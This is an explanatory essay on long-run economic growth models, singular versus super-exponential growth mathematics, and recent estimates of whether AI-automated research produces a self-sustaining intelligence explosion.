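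Output still almost certainly becomes infinite in Roodman's model when randomness is included, although he had hoped that randomness would make this only a possibility. In projections starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. These figures are conditional on the form of the equation, so they leave out the most important uncertainty, which is whether the equation still applies.

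To test that, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before a given date and compared its forecasts with actual output afterwards. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated futures, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four results since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no runs of high or low values. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than a single curve with random noise would predict, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

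By the time he published the curve, it implied much faster growth than the economy had. On the smooth version, the growth rate is one divided by the product of *B* and the years remaining. With 28 years left and *B* at 0.55, that gives 6.5 per cent for 2019, whereas the doubling between 2000 and 2019 corresponds to 3.7 per cent a year. For 2026 the curve implies almost 9 per cent, nearly twice the pace of the fastest doubling on Christiano's list. The 2047 date therefore depends on a large acceleration that should already have happened.

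Roodman reads his model's forecast of infinite output as a sign of instability and does not expect it to come true. His equations treat inventions as spreading instantly, when in fact they take time to spread. In a variant of the model, he added natural resources that the economy depletes as it grows, and output exploded and then crashed as the resources ran down. The variant fixes the rate of depletion, whereas real people would presumably change their behaviour before that happened. Even so, it reproduces the past acceleration without an endless rise, so an impossible forecast is not enough to reject accelerating growth as a description of history.

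### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different kind of curve to two million years of economic output. He assumed that the economy has passed through a few modes of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In his first version, he added the modes together. In the second, he used fewer modes and let each transition be either sudden or gradual.

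| Mode | Doubling time, modes added together | Became dominant | Doubling time, adjustable transitions | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both of Hanson's versions fit the data with an average error of under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours Hanson's versions because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

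In the adjustable version, farming replaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry took over much more gradually because it also improved farming. Neither transition requires a sudden jump in total output, because the new mode starts as a small part of the old economy. Suppose a new sector is a thousandth the size of the rest of the economy and doubles every year. After five years it is about 3 per cent of the size of the rest, and after ten it has caught up. Most of the change in national accounts would appear in the last few years.

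An observer who knew where to look might still notice such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson cautiously suggests that the new mode inside the old economy may have been the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. He also suggests that faster modes did not come sooner because each may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work. These requirements resemble the thresholds behind the Atlantic speed records, except that meeting them changes the growth rate of the whole economy.

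Hanson asked what would happen if the next transition resembled earlier ones. In his preferred version, the next mode would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A later version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time of days. Each transition is a trend break under the definitions used here, but with doublings that fast, the distinction between a trend break and a jump has little practical value. Ten years of growth at a 15-year doubling time would fit into about eleven days, so annual statistics would show an enormous jump.

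Two or three past transitions are very little to extrapolate from. Under Hanson's assumption that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. His preferred version also has the world economy moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, with the new mode overtaking the old in 2020, but the actual doubling time has stayed close to 20 years. The slow growth of recent decades is a problem for that version as well as for the hyperbola.

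### How far the ancient figures can be trusted

Both readings rely on figures for periods when people kept few counts. Scott Alexander's *1960* claims that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods could have drawn the trend and predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the estimates and concluded that most of those for premodern times are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

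Many later researchers use the population figures of the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky" and then adding, "Well, not often." Estimates of output are no more reliable. According to Asterisk's *GDP*, the economic historian Gregory Clark dismissed a standard set of estimates for the years before 1820 as fictions, partly because medieval English labourers seem to have earned several times as much as the estimates implied.

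Small errors can change the shape of the curve. If the estimate for world population in AD 1 is wrong by a factor of 1.5, the calculated growth rate for the next 1,500 years changes by about 0.03 percentage points a year, which is large relative to a rate of less than 0.1 per cent. The studies are also not independent checks on one another. Hanson, Christiano and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* all start from DeLong's series, and DeLong derived his early output figures from population estimates that Kremer had also used.

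Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well. Archaeologists' estimates of past populations, based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, often show isolated bursts of growth instead of steady acceleration. In a later exchange, Garfinkel said the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was that growth in each era was irregular, beneath a rough upper limit.

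Research on England supports the idea that growth had a starting point. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, accounting for plagues, which raised wages by reducing the number of workers. They found that productivity did not grow until about 1600 but grew from then on. This pattern looks more like a transition than a hyperbola. But the change began well over a century before the rise of factories, which people usually think of as the break. England is also only one country, and many local starts could add up to a hyperbola for the world.

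Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the unreliable figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes evidence for a continuous acceleration, but also some of the evidence against it. Records since 1500 are much better, and they show growth accelerating over several doublings. He also argued that a model with three separate exponentials deserves more initial doubt than a single curve because it has more adjustable parameters. In his view, the model's appeal comes mostly from the familiar story of distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is no more reliable than the data.

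Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Rejecting a growth rate proportional to size rules out a scale effect of one, but any positive scale effect still produces a singularity. He agreed that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that these episodes may all be over. But if each new growth mode arrives sooner and grows faster than the last, as in Hanson's sequence, an endless series of them could also reach infinity at a finite date.

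Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair for the last five centuries but generous for the period before them. World growth sped up enormously between 1500 and the 1960s, but no one has good enough evidence to claim that it had been following a precise curve since farming began.

### Steady growth in the richest countries

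Income per head in the United States, one of the leading economies, has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, as Roodman reports, and since about 1870 it has stayed very close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time, but none produced a lasting change in the growth rate. American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, so growth in total output must have slowed considerably even as growth in income per head held steady.

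Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to reconcile this constancy with the acceleration over ten thousand years. For most of that time, more output led to more of every important input to production (people, tools and knowledge). After the demographic transition, more output no longer led to more people. Without that feedback, growth went from super-exponential to closer to exponential.

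Steady growth is nevertheless hard to explain. Robert Solow's standard model produces it by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman finds that growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate if output is invested in technology as well as in workers and machines. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology too quadruples it, which leaves more to invest in the next round. Solow disliked models of this kind, and joked that they let a quantity exceed any bound "before Christmas" rather than just eventually.

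The economist Charles Jones has proposed that constant growth ultimately comes from population growth, which supplies a growing number of researchers. The American record does not fit this well, since population growth fell by three-quarters with no matching fall in the growth of income per head. A rising share of people in research, or ideas from abroad, could have kept income growing steadily for a while. Neither can do so forever, so a century and a half of steady growth is weaker evidence about the next century and a half than it appears.

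### How long constant growth could last

Even modest exponential growth becomes impossible if it continues for long enough. At 2 per cent a year, output doubles every 35 years and grows by a factor of about 400 million in 1,000 years and about 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. The last figure comes from Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021). The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so every atom would have to support more than one economy the size of today's. No one could reach most of those atoms in that time either, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. People began to farm more than 8,200 years ago, so this period is not long on the scale of human history.

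An economist can reply that output measures value, which can grow even if the amount of material used does not. A better medicine may contain no more atoms than a worse one, and one song can give more pleasure than another of the same length. Growth could therefore continue after the use of materials and energy levels off.

This reply delays the limit on growth but does not remove it. Suppose that all output today were material, that the supply of materials stopped growing and that their price held steady while total output rose by 2 per cent a year. After 1,000 years, the world's supply of food, fuel and metal would cost one part in 400 million of world income. In a population of ten billion, about 25 people on average incomes could buy all of it. Buyers would bid up the price long before then, and physical goods would keep a substantial share of spending. A sector that keeps its share but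 doesn't grow limits the growth of total output. For growth to escape that limit, people would have to find the non-material part of life hundreds of millions of times more valuable after 1,000 years than they do now, and eventually far more than that.

The ceiling gives little indication of when growth must slow or how abruptly. Output could level off over centuries, much as population is doing over decades. A faster economy would reach the limit sooner. At Hanson's doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would grow by the whole factor of 3 × 10^70 in a little over ten years, and Hanson expected any such growth mode to run into physical limits within a few decades at most. The arithmetic rules out both endless acceleration and permanent growth at a constant rate, although forecasters commonly treat constant growth as the cautious assumption.

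The supply of new ideas may become a limit much earlier. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth produced by research with the number of researchers. They found that keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell similarly in farming and medicine, and across the American economy it halved about every 13 years. Steady growth in income per head has therefore depended on a rapid increase in research effort.

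Research effort cannot rise forever if people have to supply it. If one person in a thousand did research, and the number of researchers had to double every 13 years, the entire population would be doing research after about 130 years. This calculation is crude because part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from defining progress in percentages. A 2 per cent improvement to an advanced machine is a larger absolute gain than the same percentage improvement to a simple one. The general conclusion is still clear, and the expected peak in world population makes the limit tighter.

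In Roodman's model, growth can accelerate again even while each unit of research yields less, if a richer world increases its research spending fast enough. The demographic transition has weakened that response for human researchers, so growth will probably slow gradually. The response would strengthen again if additional researchers were as easy to buy as machines, a possibility Davidson examines for advanced AI.

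## When self-reinforcing growth runs away

If machines did the research, higher output could again pay for more inventors. The outcome would then depend on how much each round of improvement added to the next and how long each round took. Economists have mostly modelled the size of the gain, but Toby Ord's recent work on intelligence explosions suggests that the length of the round matters more.

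### One equation with three outcomes

Let *A* be some measure of technology or capability. The usual equation for a process that feeds on its own results is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and *r* describes the returns. When *A* doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, kA^(r − 1), which falls over time if *r* is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. Roodman's equation for world output has the same form, with *r* equal to 1 plus his scale effect, so his estimate of 0.55 corresponds to an *r* of 1.55.

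If *A* starts at 1, the solution for any *r* other than 1 is

A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

For *r* above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when *t* equals 1/((r − 1)k). On that date *A* has no finite value. For *r* below 1, the bracket keeps growing and *A* grows with it, but no such date exists. At exactly 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, e^(kt). With *k* at 0.7 a year, the three cases separate like this:

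| Time elapsed | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.57 years (halfway) | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 6.14 years (one year to go) | 22 | 74 | about 18,600 |
| 7.14 years | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The doubling times explain the difference. At an *r* of 1.2, the first doubling takes about 11 months and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.14 years, just as the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never exceeds one. At 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

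The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through these cases with a computer algebra program, and in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he recalls being surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, although it comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. With *k* at 0.7, the singularity comes after 143 years if *r* is 1.01 and after more than 1,400 years if *r* is 1.001. Something that the equation leaves out would probably have changed long before then.

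### When machines do the research

To apply the equation to research, one has to say where *r* comes from. Most recent models of AI research start from an equation in Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52 per cent. The exponent β, above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 24 per cent.

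With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so percentage growth keeps slowing. Growth can stay constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising, and the growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of the research workforce. At the values above, 1 per cent more researchers a year would sustain technological growth of 1.5 per cent a year. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

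AI changes the equation by making the workforce depend on the technology. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the compute available for research. If AI systems do all the research, the effective workforce is *C* times *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting *CA* for *L* gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

With compute held fixed, this is the original equation, with *r* equal to 1 + λ − β. So *r* exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, which means the benefit of a larger workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2. If the two values are swapped, *r* is 0.8 and the process slows down. Whether *r* exceeds 1 in real AI research is an empirical question, and the next section covers the measurements.

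Extra compute changes the pace without changing the exponent. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, doubling compute brings the blow-up forward from 7.1 years to 4.7. At an *r* of 0.8, a one-time increase in compute speeds up research for a while, but progress still slows in percentage terms. Progress could keep accelerating only if new compute kept being added, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

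In this model, efficiency explodes. Ord points out that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name, because developers get more and more AI workers of the same quality. He thinks the model may still serve as a lower bound, since those workers could also make their successors more intelligent. But it leaves out the human researchers who still do part of the work, as well as kinds of thinking that no amount of compute would improve.

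### Several loops at once

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) brought the possibility of singularities into mainstream growth theory. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists tested I. J. Good's argument using one parameter for the returns to self-improvement. Decreasing returns make growth fade towards zero, while increasing returns send capability to infinity in finite time. They also warned that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, which the section on bottlenecks covers.

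A single parameter can mislead when several technologies help one another. Suppose that AI labour depends on the product of software efficiency and chip efficiency, and that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.4 in both fields. If only one field improves, *r* is 0.9 and progress slows. If both improve together from the same starting point, each doubling of software efficiency comes with a doubling of chip efficiency. This doubles the contribution of the growing workforce to the exponent, from 0.3 to 0.6, but leaves the 0.4 subtracted for difficulty unchanged. The exponent for each field becomes 1 + 0.6 − 0.4, or 1.2, so both fields reach infinity together, although each would have slowed down alone.

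Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general condition for super-exponential growth in a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, which forms a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which forms an economic one. The condition is met when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

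Partial automation can therefore matter a great deal. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research but only 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough, which is a strong assumption. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* reaches a similar view by informal argument. It puts the chance that a single loop could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, and considers acceleration even more likely when all three operate together.

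Automating research may even matter less for growth than automating production. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that machines able to make more machines would sharply raise growth even without automated research, whereas automated research might not do so on its own. Factories that build copies of themselves can keep multiplying without new ideas, though they still need materials, energy and time.

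### Between exponential and singular growth

All of these results inherit a feature of the power law kA^r, which is that every super-exponential path in it is also singular. Ord asks whether that comes from the world or from the choice of equation. He replaces the power law with an unspecified function, so that the speed of improvement is f(A). A small gain takes an amount of time equal to the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times all the way from the starting value to infinity gives the blow-up date:

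blow-up date = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value to infinity

Growth is singular if the integral is finite and f(A) never falls to zero as *A* rises. If the integral is infinite, *A* never becomes infinite in finite time. For f(A) = kA^r with *r* above 1, the integral gives the same date as before, 1/((r − 1)k).

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the test's integral is infinite here, so *A* stays finite at all times. It grows as a double exponential, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially.

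Under *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises roughly in step with the number of doublings so far. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about half a year, the third a third of a year and the *n*th 1/*n* of a year. The sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. After ten years there would have been about 12,000 doublings, and *A* would have some 3,700 digits but still be finite. If the *n*th doubling took 1/*n*² of a year instead, infinitely many doublings would take only 1.64 years. Moravec found the same boundary in 2003, when squaring the logarithm in a similar equation brought the singularity back.

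Economists had also separated the two kinds of growth before Ord. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that Aghion and colleagues called the first a Type I explosion and the second, singular growth, a Type II explosion. Ord added an account of when each is likely.

Ord can imagine *A* log *A* arising naturally. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows because useful results spread, total progress could be proportional to *A* times its logarithm. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the singularity, preferred this form for the same reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort would push a process out of it. This would matter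 little if improvement were truly continuous.

### How long each round takes

Improvement happens in steps, because a new AI system can help with research only after somebody has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord compares this to a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice. In AI research, the steps can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

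If every step takes the same time, growth can never be singular (reach infinity in a finite time), because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², *A* grows from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If *A* instead gains A² at the end of each unit, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Its doubling time soon shrinks towards zero, but *A* is finite after every step. The same holds if the steps get shorter but never shorter than some minimum.

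A singularity therefore requires the steps to shrink towards zero quickly enough. By Ord's theorem, *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite total and the gains from all the steps do not. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the steps last 1, 1/2, 1/3 months and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the total time is infinite. Now suppose the *n*th step lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to *A*. The steps take about 101 months in total and the gains still add up to infinity, so *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

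In the continuous equation, a steeper slope can come from larger gains or shorter steps, and the equation doesn't distinguish between them. In a model with discrete steps, larger gains alone can make growth super-exponential but can't make it infinite in finite time. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity should be the default expectation for AI improving AI. The six-year singularity in the network model of Davidson and colleagues is the point at which growth becomes infinite in an equation. Any minimum delay between successive improvements would remove the infinity, though not necessarily the steep growth before it.

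The oldest worked example comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning. In Ord's simplified version, computers take over the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of speed makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the infinite series of doublings ends at 48 months. But a factory needs some minimum time to produce a new generation of chips. The table shows what happens if that minimum is one month.

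| Doubling | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 36 | 36 |
| 3rd | 42 | 42 |
| 4th | 45 | 45 |
| 5th | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6th | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7th | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 20th | 47.99995 | 61.5 |

The two histories are identical for the first 46.5 months, almost 97 per cent of the time to the supposed singularity. After that, the version with a minimum doubling time grows exponentially, doubling every month. On the day when speed should have become infinite, it is 64 times its starting value. Another year of monthly doublings multiplies speed by 4,096, which would have taken 24 years at the original pace. Annual measurements would therefore show a jump of 23 years ahead of trend, while monthly measurements would show jumps of a little under two years each. For an overseer, the minimum doubling time is more useful to know than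 whether speed could become infinite.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used somewhat different equations. He assumed that computing costs halved every four years, and counted time from the point when $100 million could buy machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists. Machines bought after that point joined the community and sped up the fall in costs. Spending $100 million a year led to an "infinity point" after 4.6 years, $10 million a year after 11.1 years and $1 million a year after 21.5 years. A hundredfold cut in spending made the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid, but he thought the scientific community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

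### Four phases of an intelligence explosion

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training run of a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. That software is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so rewriting it would probably stop producing gains if the model stayed the same. Automation could shorten every loop by a large factor, but each would eventually be limited by a delay that automation could not remove.

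If each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, this gives a sequence that Ord numbers from zero:

- Phase 0 is exponential growth at the speed of human research.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so this phase is super-exponential.
- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
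- In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and the curve bends into the top of an S.

The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could set the ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself. Ord's sequence assumes a constant factor. If each round added a constant amount instead, phase 2 would be a straight line.

Like Hanson's growth modes, the sequence moves from a slow exponential to a fast one, but Ord derives his phases from a mechanism, while Hanson fitted his modes to past output. The sequence also suggests why forecasters could err in both directions. During phase 1, a hyperbola might fit the data best, but it would wrongly predict growth to infinity. In phase 2, someone who noticed that the growth rate had stopped rising might conclude that the danger had passed, even though capability was increasing faster than ever.

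### Cities that outrun their innovations

A model of cities suggests another way a blow-up might not happen. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes and found that measures of wealth and innovation rise with population to the power of about 1.2, and infrastructure to the power of about 0.8. A city with twice the population therefore produces about 2.3 times as much wealth with about 1.7 times as much road and cable.

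In their growth equation, a city spends part of what it produces on the upkeep of its inhabitants and uses the rest to grow. With an exponent of 0.8, upkeep eventually takes up everything the city produces, and the city settles at a fixed size, much as an animal does. With an exponent of 1.2, a city that starts with a surplus would reach an infinite population at a finite date. Since resources are limited, growth must stop before then. EDF's *How do we bridge the gap between growing cities and finite resources?* (2013) reports that the physicist Geoffrey West sees collapse as the risk. A major innovation can prevent collapse by changing the conditions of growth, which puts the city on a new curve where the population would become infinite at a later date.

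Each innovation delays the blow-up for less time than the one before, because the new curve starts from a larger population. In the simple equation with an *r* of 1.2, starting from ten times the size cuts the time to the blow-up by 37 per cent. If the first interval lasted 50 years and each innovation only restarted the same curve at ten times the size, the intervals would total about 136 years. The city would need infinitely many innovations in a finite time, which is the condition in Ord's theorem again. Since a new technology takes some minimum time to invent and spread, the cycle would have to end in slower growth or collapse.

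The model is weak as a forecast for actual cities. Its exponents come from comparing different cities, and a single city may not follow the same pattern as it grows. The model also assumes that surplus wealth leads to more inhabitants, which stopped being true for the world as a whole with the demographic transition. Still, growth that looks smooth from a distance can depend on a series of well-timed rescues, each of which has to come sooner than the last.

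### What measurements can reveal

Ord argues that measuring whether the *r* in these models exceeds 1 can neither confirm nor exclude singular growth, because a blow-up depends on the whole path to infinity. Suppose that the speed of improvement is proportional to A^1.2 until *A* reaches 1,000, and to *A* after that. Every measurement below 1,000 would suggest a singularity that will never happen. A process could also begin with an exponent of 0.8 and blow up later because a new kind of hardware raised the returns.

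Even if the power law held forever, measurements of *r* close to 1 would do little to establish whether or when growth would blow up. An estimate of 1.05, give or take 0.1, would be a good result by the standards of the field. With *k* at 0.7, the upper end of that range implies a blow-up after 9.5 years, the central value implies one after 29 years, and the lower end implies none. Ord still counts an *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an *r* below 1 as some evidence against. He would also consider evidence on how *r* is changing and how far the generation time could fall, which suggests tracking generation times directly.

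Singular growth can also look harmless until very late. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each unit of new knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a constant factor. When a fixed number of humans produce the knowledge, computing improves at the familiar exponential rate. When computers produce it at a rate proportional to their own speed, both knowledge and speed become infinite on the same date. If the process takes a year, computers are a million times as fast half a minute before the end as at the start. The index of knowledge has by then risen only from 0 to 14, so an analyst who followed it would have had almost no warning.

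Automated research could be unsafe even if singular growth is impossible. In the earlier example, where research runs at ten times its old speed, a company six months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be five years of progress. Ord expects such gaps to favour a winner-take-all race. He also expects larger differences between one model and the next, with fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate power. Safety research would fall behind, he expects, if it sped up less than other research. Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, large rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, and remarked that people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

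## How strong the feedback is in AI research

In the models above, automated research speeds itself up if a larger AI workforce increases the pace of progress more than the growing difficulty of the problems reduces it. Since 2025 several economists have tried to measure which effect is larger, using data on AI companies and published research. Most of their central estimates are close to the point where the two effects balance, and the margins of error usually include both outcomes.

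### Three factors and a threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow one trip round the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three is above one:

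return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The *return to research* is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the earlier notation it is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when the exponent *r* is above 1. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1.

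Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many standard tests. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute has gone with a score about 15 points higher, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in compute, so they use 6.5 for the third factor.

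They found almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, the research gained per unit of capability, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × this factor must exceed one, each extra ECI point has to raise research output by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

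The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI saved engineers any time. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, but reaching the threshold would take about a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

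### How far the inputs could be wrong

Several weaknesses suggest that 9 per cent is too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or at most 4 per cent per point. Both surveys asked about people's own tasks, but research also needs compute for experiments, so a fourfold gain for engineers increases research effort less than fourfold. The calculation also combines figures for two models, since the staff survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

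But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also suggest estimating the same factor from company budgets. It equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much the quality of those researchers counts relative to their quantity. Studies from 2023 imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the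 part of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That part must have been under 1 per cent at the start, but its current size can't be worked out from the growth alone.

The threshold changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table applies the formula to four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, again assuming that research effort triples every year.

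| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (main training stage) | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% | 3-fold |

If the tenfold estimate is right, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough. The conclusion that the feedback loop falls short therefore depends on the figures used for algorithmic progress. Few people outside the companies can check those figures, because developers have published little since 2024 about the compute used for their models.

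### Other estimates of the return to research

In earlier work, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen once AI did all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it. For example, the compute needed to run an image recognition system of a given quality fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers doubled more slowly than that, the return was above one, meaning that each doubling of researchers came with more than one doubling of efficiency. Eth and Davidson judged that software in several fields had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

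The figures vary by field. Ege Erdil and colleagues found a return of 0.83 for chess programs, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put it at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the added compute, which would make the true return lower. But most of these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage, which would make the true return higher.

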